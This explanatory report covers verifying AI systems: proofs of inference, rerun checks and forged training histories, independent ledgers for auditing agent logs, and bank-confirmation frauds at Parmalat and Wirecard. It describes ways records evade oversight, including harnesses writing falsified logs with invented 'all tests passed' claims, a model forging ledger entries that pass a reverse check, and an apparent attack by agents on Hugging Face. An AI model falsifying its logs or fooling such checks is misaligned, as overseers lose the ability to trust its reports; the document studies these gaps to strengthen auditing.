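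FlashProve's default proof also covers only one generated token per request. An optional mode checks every token, but less strictly, allowing some departures from the model's top choice. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol's security, but Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code agree. Anthropic released FlashProve as a research prototype and has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

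In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid an integer copy by checking random parts of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song, an independent researcher, ran the main proving test on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

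### Rerunning parts of a training run

A proof of inference does not show how the developer trained the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference, partly because it is long, often randomised and orders of magnitude more complex. It also describes ZkAudit, a design in which the developer proves that committed weights came from training on a committed dataset. Auditors can later ask questions about the weights or the dataset and receive answers with proofs.

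Proofs of training are still very slow to produce. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving the covered operations for 512 tokens took 130.6 seconds on a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a single prover would need about 8,000 years for a trillion training tokens. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang nevertheless dispute the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for the largest training runs.

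A verifier can use less computation by repeating only a sample of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed this as a way to prove that someone had done the work of training a model. The developer saves copies of the weights during training and records its settings and which data it used in which order. As in the proposals for chips that record training, the verifier starts from one saved copy, Wᵢ₋₁, and repeats the training that should produce the next, Wᵢ. That segment passes if the result is close enough to Wᵢ.

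The result will rarely equal Wᵢ exactly, because rounding differences between machines accumulate over many training steps. The verifier has to allow some error, and a forger can exploit that allowance.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adapts the method to show which data went into a model, an approach it calls proof-of-training-data. The developer commits to a random seed beforehand, which makes it harder to pass off previously trained weights as random starting weights. The verifier reruns only a few segments of training but applies tests that take less computation to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's error on test data.

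Rerunning a segment normally requires access to the developer's weights and data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests giving the verifier only hashes and running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer would first confirm that the cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage.

### Forged training histories

A forged history, or spoof, passes verification but takes less computation to produce than honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describe spoofs built backwards from the finished weights. Broadly, the forger invents a series of copies that differ from each other by no more than the allowed error, and alters the data so that training on it barely moves the weights.

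The 2021 paper found that honest reruns usually differ more early in training than later, and suggested tightening the limit as training progresses. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* divides the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment. An error of 0.1 is 1% if the weights moved by 10, but 100% if they moved by 0.1, so placing the copies close together no longer helps an attacker. These defences worked against known attacks, but they don't rule out new ones in the way a cryptographic proof is meant to.

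| | Signed training record | Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Rerun training segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must trust | The training service and whoever controls its key | The cryptography and the verification software | The error limit and the cluster used for reruns |
| Cost for current models | Hashing and signing, negligible next to training | Roughly 40 to 95 times the cost of running the model | In proportion to the share repeated: 1% of a 100-day run takes a day on the same cluster |
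| What remains unproved | That the list of inputs is complete and the descriptions are true | How the developer trained the model, which filters and tools surround it, and any answer without a proof | Segments outside the sample, and separate training runs |

Rerunning a small sample is better at exposing a largely invented history than at exposing a brief addition. If the developer used forbidden data in one of 1,000 segments, an auditor who reran ten at random would have a 1% chance of picking that segment.

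An auditor can also combine these methods. If the developer signs its list of inputs during training and an outsider keeps the hash, the developer can't change the list after learning which segments the auditor will rerun. The auditor then has to link the last saved weights to the integer copy that customers use. Sable's conversion program always produces the same copy from the same weights, so an auditor with access to those weights could run the program and check that the result matches the published commitment.

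## Checking a log against a record kept by someone else

An outside checkpoint can show an auditor that nobody has edited an agent's log since the checkpoint, but not that the log was complete to begin with. Zhao proves that the audited party's own records can't show this either, even if it signs them. The auditor needs a second record, from a writer the audited party doesn't control. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a record for five agent harnesses and measured how many falsified logs it exposed.

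### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if it fixes its policy, scope, records and decision rule in advance and the auditor can obtain those records. "Our agent is safe" and "a person approves every external email" both fail this test. Zhao narrows the second to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, the authorization server's record that a person approved that recipient and file beforehand.

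The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records capture every action the claim covers, and each action met the policy.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one of those actions broke the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing one.

### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the agent sent emails a, b and c in March. It had valid grants for a and b but none for c, and its log omits c. If the agent had sent only a and b, the log would be the same, including every hash and signature, but the firm's claim would be true instead of false.

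A decision rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't. Zhao calls a rule sound if it never returns either verdict wrongly, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". The same holds for any two histories that leave identical records when the claim is true in only one of them.

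Giving an outsider a checkpoint doesn't change the result, because the checkpoint summarises the entries that the audited party submitted, and it never submitted c. A log can therefore have integrity without being complete. No sound rule can support the claim if a violation could have happened without changing any independent record.

The proof assumes that the audited party writes its own records and may leave actions out, but never records an action it didn't take. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those records. Finally, it assumes that when an independent writer logs an approval for a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

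The impossibility result would still hold if the audited party also invented entries, because that only adds to the histories that fit the same log. The assumptions matter more when an auditor wants to report a violation. The auditor then needs the independent records to be accurate and relies on the agent's own entry to attribute the email to the agent. The auditor can reasonably trust that entry, since a firm rarely gains by inventing a violation against itself, but trusting the gateway is harder to justify if the same firm runs it.

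Because the claim covers every email in March, a single violation refutes it, even if other records are missing. To confirm the claim, the auditor would have to rule out emails that nobody recorded. But when the violation consists of a missing grant, establishing it requires the server's log to be complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved one.

### Four emails in three logs

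In Zhao's teaching case, the agent writes one log, the authorization server another and the mail gateway a third.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19, 4 March | Names a grant | A user approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and file | Delivered at 10:02:15, hash matches | Met the policy |
| tx-23, 6 March | Confirmation in the chat window, no grant | Log complete, no matching grant | Delivered to a press address, hash matches | Violation |
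| tx-31 | No grant | Log for that hour lost | Not described | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Sent from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The fourth email has no grant either, but that doesn't yet establish a violation. An employee may have sent it from the shared account, and the claim doesn't cover emails sent that way.

The verdict on the March claim is "contradicted" because of email tx-23. Without that email, the claim would be undecidable. To support the claim, the auditor would need a gateway log that is complete for March, a way to tell the agent's emails from a person's, and a matching grant for every email the agent sent.

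The second record also needs enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao extends, distinguishes logging an action from logging enough to reconstruct it. A log may show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data it returned. Zhao notes that a draft identity standard for agents has the same weakness. The standard's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so an auditor with only those fields couldn't match an email to its grant.

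### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false records

Zhao did not test the method on a real agent. Dai and colleagues first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks that people use, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, most of them in versions from August 2026. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other thirteen had no such log.

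A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor reached the same verdict in fifteen of sixteen cases and also found no framework that qualified. People rechecked only the one disputed verdict and upheld the first model's verdict. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the record kept by one harness, aider, and made the harness falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness computed each hash after writing the false record.

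SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, omitted tool calls from its records even when no one interfered with it. It accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, or includes a setting the harness doesn't recognise, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 records lacked at least one call. In total, 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing.

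These gaps were much rarer with Claude Sonnet 5. By a slightly stricter count, 4 of 28 SWE-agent records were misleading with that model, compared with 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. An auditor who has checked a harness with one model should therefore check it again when the developer switches models.

### Readers who see only the log

Dai and colleagues tested whether three language models and a panel of volunteers could notice a false record from the text alone. They copied 115 records and removed, altered or added one message in each copy. They revised their editing method until a Claude model, shown the original and the edited copy side by side, could no longer reliably pick the edited one. The models and volunteers in the test saw only one version at a time.

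| Reader | Flagged altered copies | Flagged clean copies | Named the software fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence actually corroborated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 91% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 74% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 81% | 94% | 48% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% | 11 of 14 tasks | – | – |

Claude was best at telling altered copies from clean ones, but its flags would still be of little use if few records were altered. If 100 of 10,000 records were altered, Claude would flag about 49 of them and roughly 500 of the 9,900 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

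The last two columns cover the passages the models quoted to support their answers. A passage counts as corroborated if it is supported by something other than the agent's own words. This standard is lenient because it accepts tool output that the harness itself recorded, but all three models still overrated their evidence. An AI auditor that reads logs could make the same mistake and report a finding as independently supported when only the agent had said it.

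Omissions were especially hard to detect. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged as doubtful 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. DeepSeek flagged 11 of 14 honest records and only 8 of the 14 incomplete ones. Both models did better with the invented paragraph. Claude flagged it in all 14 records when asked about faithfulness, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

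### An outside ledger read in both directions

Whatever a harness writes in its log, it has to call a model and act on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues recorded both kinds of activity in a ledger that the harness doesn't control. All the harness's traffic to the model must pass through a proxy program, which logs each request and reply. Another program logs every process that starts and every file that changes. The ledger is hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.

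They split the ledger and the harness's record into units, each of which is one message from the model, the details of one tool call, or one tool output. If L is the set of units in the ledger and R the set in the record, the comparison is

omitted = L \ R  
invented or altered = R \ L

where L \ R means everything in L that is not in R. Dai and colleagues call the search for omissions the query and the search for inventions the reverse check. In the runs where aider claimed that the tests had passed, the reverse check looked for that paragraph in the ledger and found no model reply containing it. An auditor could also run the comparison without asking a reader to judge anything. In the runs driven by Claude, simply giving the ledger to the models did not improve their answers about the fault.

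Some text in R is missing from L for legitimate reasons, such as a notice that the harness writes for itself. The reverse check therefore needs a short list of exemptions for each log format. Dai and colleagues defined these by the text's position, never by its wording, because a forger could copy exempt wording.

| Records tested | Falsified records found | Clean records the reverse check flagged |
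|---|---|---|
| aider, made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, with the originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek runs, each record read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 under the exemptions named beforehand, 1 under the full list |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

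The result of 64 out of 66 is the best evidence because Dai and colleagues fixed the rules before the records existed. The query reported missing units in 15 of the 84 clean records, but these were real omissions by SWE-agent, so none were false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 3.5%, even if the runs were independent. When Dai and colleagues compared clean records with the ledger from a different task, the reverse check flagged all 199, so the absence of false alarms is not due to rules too loose to catch anything.

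In the DeepSeek runs, where the log format was new, most of the 37 false alarms came from a run's last tool output, which the harness records but never sends back to the model. Dai and colleagues had exempted this output for one format and extended the exemption to two more after reading the records. An auditor working with an unfamiliar harness should expect similar false alarms at first and test any new exemption on fresh records.

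### Gaps in the ledger

Exempting the last output also means that changes to it can go undetected. In the 66 falsified records, the reverse check missed one altered message, a final test result changed from "FAILED" to "PASSED". A dishonest developer might want to make exactly this change. The ledger contains only the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, not the text of the result.

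The exit code also helps when a harness gives false results to both the model and the auditor. Dai and colleagues altered failing test results before they reached the model or the log, so the false results entered the ledger with the model's traffic. Comparing exit codes caught all 11 altered runs and flagged none of 14 normal runs.

They also gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to add a false entry that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same run succeeded, because the reverse check tested only whether the sentence was in the ledger, not how often. An agent that had truthfully reported a passing test once could therefore appear to have reported it again after a later change. A stricter rule, which lets each ledger entry match only one log entry, stopped all 50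 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

The experiments covered five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each. An agent that works for days, or passes jobs to other agents, could produce kinds of innocent mismatches that these tests didn't include.

### If the operator keeps the ledger

Dai and colleagues assumed that the harness might produce a false log but that the operator, who runs the ledger, was honest. In an audit of an AI developer, the same company may control both the harness and the ledger. It could then rewrite the ledger to match a false log, and the two-way comparison would show no discrepancy.

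The model provider may hold a copy that the operator can't change. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. The two checks also gave the same results with the provider's copies as with the ledger. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The provider's copies cover traffic with the model but not the commands the agent ran.

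An auditor can't count on the model provider still having its copies. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and customers approved for "zero data retention" can have their content left out. For those customers, OpenAI also ignores any request to store a response in its two main text services. A log kept for the AI Act's six-month minimum could therefore outlast the provider's copy by five months. The auditor should ask for copies to be stored before the audit period begins and get them directly from the provider, since an operator could forge copies it passed on. If the audited developer runs its own model, the provider's copy is also an internal record.

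### Receipts from the services an agent calls

The services that an agent uses could also keep the second record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which each service signs a receipt for the calls it receives. The receipt gives the type of action, the result status, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public transparency log. The token issuer signs the agent's access token, which contains the owner's encryption key, so a compromised agent can't substitute another key.

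The operator can't forge the service's receipts because it doesn't have its signing key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software running the agent signs the receipts instead. These receipts can expose a model that reports five search results when the tool returned three, but not an operator who controls the software.

Figuera acknowledges that an action that doesn't call a service leaves no receipt, and that a service could collude with the operator. Services also have little reason to issue receipts today. In Zhao's terms, receipts could support a claim about all of an agent's payments only if every payment had to pass through a service that issued receipts. If the agent's owner is the audited party, the auditor also needs the owner's help to decrypt the receipts.

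Under a draft submitted to the IETF, the operator would instead send signed, numbered records of an agent's actions to an independent custodian, which would check the sequence for gaps. A gap would reveal that the operator had withheld a record, but the check would miss any action the operator never numbered, for the reason given in Zhao's proof.

### Privacy and storage

Keeping a second record also means storing another copy of whatever the agent handled. The ledger in *Hearsay* contains complete exchanges with the model, which in an office could include customers' letters or medical details. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a study of auditing agents that use tools, warns that such logs can retain sensitive content and identifiers, and calls for access controls, data minimisation and limits on retention.

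Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs. For the email claim, these would be the time, the recipient, the attachment's hash and the program that sent the email, so the gateway would not have to store the message. A ledger that has to expose any invented sentence is harder to shrink. Storing only hashes would hide the text, but each message in the log would then have to match the ledger's version exactly, and harnesses often shorten or reformat messages when logging them.

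Storage and speed are smaller obstacles. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the information the ledger needed took up 1.08 times as much space as the harnesses' own records. The ledger Dai and colleagues stored was larger, at 2.78 times the size of those records, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the ledger kept each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to a typical model call.

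## Forged bank confirmations at Parmalat and Wirecard

Financial auditors have long checked a company's books against records kept by others. To verify a bank balance, they ask the bank, whose reply is called an external confirmation. The Italian dairy company Parmalat and the German payments company Wirecard each reported holding billions of euros that did not exist. Both companies' auditors had accepted documents that appeared to come from outside the company.

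### How an external confirmation works

Suppose a company's books show €40 million in a bank account. With the company's permission, the auditor asks the bank how much the company held there on the last day of the financial year. The bank replies to the auditor, who compares the answer with the books. A careful auditor leaves the amount blank on the request, so someone at the bank has to look it up instead of agreeing with a printed figure. The auditor can also ask about any other accounts or loans, which helps test whether the books are complete.

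The company has to authorise the bank to answer, but its staff should not handle the request or the reply. An employee asked to post the request can keep it and forge a reply, and an employee who receives the bank's reply can replace it. If the auditor posts the request to an address supplied by the company, it may reach an accomplice. The auditor therefore has to find the bank's address independently, send the request, and have the bank reply directly to the auditor.

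Most requests to banks are "positive": the auditor wants an answer whether or not the figure is right. A "negative" request asks for a reply only if the figure is wrong. This gives weaker evidence because silence may mean that nobody read the letter.

If a positive request goes unanswered, the auditor sends it again and then looks for other evidence, such as the customer's later payment of an invoice or a bank balance viewed directly on the bank's system. If the reply is essential and nothing else can replace it, the auditor can't give the accounts a clean opinion.

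### Parmalat's account at Bank of America

According to the SEC's *Complaint* of December 2003, Parmalat's Cayman Islands subsidiary Bonlat claimed to hold €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. The account did not exist. Bonlat's auditors relied on a forged bank confirmation when they certified its financial statements, and Parmalat included the false balance in the group's consolidated financial statements.

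The forged document was dated 6 March 2003, according to *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* The SEC did not explain in its complaint how the auditors sent their request or how the forgery reached them. Later that year, under pressure from the Italian market regulator Consob, Bonlat's auditor Grant Thornton asked Bank of America about the account. The bank answered in a three-line fax. Parmalat said the bank told the auditor on 17 December that Bonlat had no account there. The bank's direct reply exposed the forgery after nine months. Parmalat announced the shortfall on 19 December, and a court declared it insolvent on 27 December.

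An outsider could have become suspicious without contacting the bank. Between August and November 2003, Parmalat was trying to borrow $100 million from American investors despite supposedly having almost €4 billion available. On 9 December, members of the Tanzi family, which ran the company, met a New York private equity firm and mentioned a shortage of cash. The firm's representatives said that the accounts showed plenty of cash. Stefano Tanzi, the chairman's son, replied that the money was not there and that Parmalat really had only €500 million, the SEC alleged.

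Italian police arrested the former chairman and a partner of Grant Thornton's former Italian affiliate, according to The Independent's *Grant Thornton hit by SEC fraud indictment*. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge in New York dismissed three lawsuits against Bank of America and Grant Thornton. But the docket in Justia's *Bondi v. Grant Thornton International* shows the litigation was still active in 2011.

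### Wirecard's escrow accounts

Wirecard claimed that three partner companies, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, processed card payments in Asia on its behalf. It also claimed that most of the money the partners owed it went into escrow accounts, where a trustee held it as security against the partners' losses from the business.

In October 2019, after the Financial Times questioned whether this business was real, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) examines payments that the partners had supposedly made between 2016 and 2018. Bank statements supported €85 million paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank, but for about €1 billion supposedly paid into escrow, KPMG received only the trustee's confirmations.

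The trustee's quarterly confirmations gave a balance but no individual payments. Wirecard's accountants then entered a lump sum to bring the books up to that balance. KPMG found no difference between the books and the balances the trustee had confirmed to Wirecard's auditor, EY. But the match was nearly worthless as evidence, because the accountants had taken their figures from the confirmations. An auditor who compares two records has to make sure nobody produced one from the other.

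The trustee was a separate company, so its letters resembled external confirmations. But Wirecard had appointed it, and KPMG received no evidence that Wirecard had ever assessed its reliability. The bank that supposedly held the money would have been a better source.

### What KPMG could not verify

KPMG asked for statements or a confirmation from that bank and received neither. It was told that the trustee had ended its contract in late 2019 and no longer answered questions. A second trustee, an Asian law firm, had supposedly moved the money to two other banks that December.

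| Evidence for the money at the two new banks | Source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account statements | Electronic copies | Named the second trustee but not Wirecard |
| A statement in March 2020 that one bank held the money for Wirecard | An employee at a branch, speaking to KPMG in person | Did not come from the department responsible for confirmations |
| Written bank confirmations, also from March 2020 | Scans that EY passed on | KPMG had not received them from the banks |

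KPMG's visit to the branch shows that an auditor may go to the right bank and still speak to the wrong person. KPMG also noticed that one bank's written confirmation put each of two balances €1,000 lower than the statements did. It was told that the first €1,000 in each account belonged to the trustee. That was plausible, but comparing the confirmation with the statements could not establish whether either was genuine.

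KPMG wanted direct replies from the banks' central departments but had not received them when it finished its report on 27 April 2020, a delay it attributed to the coronavirus. It concluded that it could not say whether the revenue existed. In Zhao's terms, the claim was undecidable. Wirecard gave a more favourable account in its *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), claiming that the revenue had been verified by the standards of an annual audit. It listed balance confirmations from the partners and trustees among the supporting documents.

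KPMG had also begun to analyse more than 200 million records of card transactions from December 2019. The totals matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%, and KPMG had not yet found any reason to seriously doubt their authenticity. In September 2026 the presiding judge in the criminal trial said the court had found no indication that the partner business existed, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). If he is right, KPMG was comparing one set of invented figures with another. KPMG still planned to ask a sample of merchants to confirm their transactions, which would have tested the data against evidence from outside Wirecard and its partners.

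Wirecard's former head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, admitted forging documents to meet some of KPMG's requests, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). The documents concerned a €50 million payment that Wirecard had received in 2018, supposedly from an escrow account. Von Erffa denied involvement in the wider fraud.

### The missing €1.9 billion

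In June 2020 the two banks, BDO Unibank and Bank of the Philippine Islands, said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents bearing their names were forged. On 16 and 17 June EY told the German financial regulator that it had received false balance confirmations for €1.9 billion. *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), the AfD's dissenting opinion in the parliamentary inquiry, recounts that Wirecard admitted on 18 June that EY could not find sufficient evidence of the money. Four days later the company announced that the €1.9 billion was missing, according to the *Fast track peer review report Wirecard* by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. Wirecard filed for insolvency that week.

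EY rightly refused to certify Wirecard's 2019 accounts because they included a balance that no bank would confirm, but it had certified the accounts for earlier years.

### The findings against EY

A special investigator for the German parliament listed about 11 occasions on which EY failed to take steps to uncover the fraud, according to Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard*, which quotes a Bloomberg report based on an anonymous source. The investigator reportedly found that EY's evidence came from Wirecard's own statements rather than from neutral parties such as banks.

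In April 2023 APAS, Germany's audit regulator, fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, as Reuters' *German regulator hands EY 2-year audit ban over Wirecard scandal* reported. APAS also penalised five current and former EY auditors. It did not formally decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

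When Wirecard collapsed, EY called the case an elaborate and sophisticated fraud involving several parties around the world, and argued that even a robust audit might not uncover such collusion. This is a fair defence for the forged bank papers of March 2020, since KPMG, hired specifically to look for irregularities, could not resolve the question either. The defence is much weaker for the earlier years if the special investigator's reported finding is correct, because a conspiracy among Wirecard's managers, partners and trustee could not have controlled an honest bank's reply to a letter sent directly by EY.

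### The court cases in 2026

Thousands of investors want damages from EY, which, unlike Wirecard's former managers, can pay. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed that they could not pursue EY in a model case, which settles common questions for many plaintiffs at once. Model cases cover false information given to the capital market, and the courts held that claims over EY's audit opinions fell outside that scope. A Bavarian court had reasoned earlier in the case that Wirecard's management, not EY, published the accounts. Investors can still sue individually, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal*.

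The lead plaintiff's lawyers expect to resume suspended lawsuits in Munich. In Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), they acknowledge the court's comment that EY is liable only for intentional harm that offends public policy, but believe their evidence meets that test. BR's *Wirecard-Musterverfahren* (2025) reports that EY denies owing any damages, whether investors sue together or separately.

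The criminal trial of three former managers began in Munich in December 2022. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, says he knew nothing and that others diverted real profits. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges. Von Erffa denies being an accomplice. dpa-AFX's *WDH/Wirecard* reports that on the trial's 298th day the presiding judge discussed with the defence a schedule with a verdict on 14 January 2027, though further delays were possible. Jan Marsalek, the executive Braun blames, has been a fugitive since 2020.

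### AS 2310, ISA 505 and electronic services

In September 2023 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) adopted a new version of its confirmation standard, AS 2310 (PCAOB, *Release No. 2023-008*, 2023). The previous version dated from 1991 (Journal of Accountancy, *New PCAOB standard addresses confirmation in the audit*, 2023). The new version applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, so a company with a December year-end was first audited under it for 2025.

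Under AS 2310, auditors must confirm cash held by third parties or get equally direct evidence from the third party's own records. The auditor must choose what to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. Negative requests alone are not enough. The standard also specifies, with examples, when failed confirmation requires auditors to use other procedures, as the SEC noted when it approved the change.

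ISA 505, the international counterpart to AS 2310, also requires auditors to control confirmation requests and have replies sent directly to them. If a reply looks unreliable, they must investigate further. Unlike AS 2310, ISA 505 does not require auditors to confirm every company's cash. The international standards did not change when the PCAOB adopted its new rule, according to IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310*. ISA 505 had been in force for years when Wirecard failed, so better wording alone would probably not have prevented the fraud.

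The PCAOB says it adopted the new American standard partly because of the growing use of electronic communication and intermediaries. Many auditors now send requests through an online service that maintains a directory of banks and carries messages in both directions. This makes it harder for a company to intercept a letter or supply a false address, but auditors then depend on the service to check who is behind each entry. A single false registration or stolen login could mislead many auditors at once. AS 2310 therefore requires auditors to assess the service's controls and whether the audited company could override them. Even a secure service can't correct a request sent to the wrong party. If Wirecard's trustee had been registered, it could have sent false confirmations through the service, as it did by letter.

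### Confirmation from cloud and model providers

An AI auditor could ask a cloud provider how much computing a developer used, or ask a model provider for its stored copies of an agent's calls. The reply counts as external confirmation only if the auditor identifies the provider independently, contacts the department responsible for such requests and receives the answer directly. A billing export forwarded by the developer, or a letter from a reseller it chose, would have the same weakness as Wirecard's trustee confirmations. The developer would normally have to authorise the reply, and the auditor should ask about all its accounts, because confirming one account would not reveal a training run on another. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of model calls for their own experiment, not to audit a company. It is unclear whether any AI audit has obtained an external confirmation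 from a provider.

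## Chain of custody from developer to auditor

A chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. EY passed Wirecard's bank confirmations to KPMG as scans, so KPMG could not tell who had handled them on the way. A complete chain lets an auditor trace a file back to when someone collected it, but no further. When outside researchers investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had collected almost everything the researchers read.

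### Copying a log without changing it

The main international guideline for collecting digital evidence is ISO/IEC 27037, published in 2012. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice in its Special Publication 800-86, written for teams that respond to computer break-ins. Suppose an auditor wants an email agent's March log and goes to collect it on 2 June:

1. **Identify the source.** The auditor notes which server holds the log, which software writes it, who administers it and where backups may exist.
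2. **Copy without altering.** For a physical disk, the auditor uses a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read the disk but not write to it. In a cloud service, the auditor takes a snapshot, a frozen copy of the storage at one moment.
3. **Hash at collection.** The auditor hashes the source and the copy, checks that the values match, and records the value, the time and the software used.
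4. **Record each transfer.** Whenever the copy changes hands, both people sign for it, note the reason and check the hash again.
5. **Analyse a copy.** The auditor locks the first copy away and works on another, so that a mistake does no lasting harm and someone else can repeat the analysis.

The auditor has to freeze a running log before hashing it, because the next entry would change the hash. Some evidence can't be frozen, such as the memory of a running computer, which changes slightly when it is copied. ISO/IEC 27037 allows this if the examiner records and justifies the change.

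These steps also protect the developer, who can use the hash to show that the auditor did not alter the file. They can't detect changes made before the auditor took the first hash, such as an engineer deleting an entry.

### Authenticating a log in an American court

Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims. A witness can identify the item, or an engineer can describe the system that produced it and show that the system gives accurate results. The threshold is low, so a gap in the chain of custody usually affects how much weight the jury gives the evidence rather than whether the jury sees it.

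Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace a live witness for two kinds of electronic evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and the certificate must show that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the certificate describes how the person identified the copy, normally by matching its hash to the original's. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge either certificate before trial.

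For the March log, an engineer might certify the agent harness under Rule 902(13), and a technician might certify the copy under Rule 902(14). The engineer could be honest but wrong, since an engineer could easily be unaware that a harness omits tool calls, as SWE-agent did in Dai and colleagues' tests. The technician's certificate would be sound, but it would establish only that the copy matched an incomplete log. In court, the opposing party has a strong incentive to look for such faults, but an audit has no opposing party, so the auditor has to look for them.

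### Export, read-only access and collection

Auditors can get a developer's records in three main ways.

| Method | What the auditor controls | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer exports the records | The wording of the request | Edit, invent or omit entries; choose the search terms; leave out timestamps and older versions |
| The auditor gets read-only access to the live system | Which records to look at, and in what order | Alter records beforehand or between visits; hide some through the account's permissions; present a doctored copy of the system |
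| The auditor collects the records | The copying tool, the time of collection and the first hash | Alter records beforehand; keep some on systems it hasn't disclosed; write a false log from the start |

If the developer exports the log for the auditor, an engineer who wants to hide an email can delete its entry and recompute the hash chain before sending the file. Giving the auditor read-only access instead makes this riskier, because the engineer doesn't know which records the auditor will open. But records may change or disappear after the auditor reads them, so the auditor needs to keep a hashed copy of anything that supports a finding. Collecting the log at short notice gives the engineer less time to alter it. Exposing changes made before collection still requires an outside checkpoint or a second record of the agent's activity.

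Developers have a legitimate reason to resist letting auditors collect records, since every copy can leak. METR, which holds confidential material from several AI companies, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. As a compromise, the records could stay on the developer's premises while the auditor takes only their hashes. If a regulator later demanded the same files, the auditor could use the hashes to check whether they had changed.

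### Six days at OpenAI

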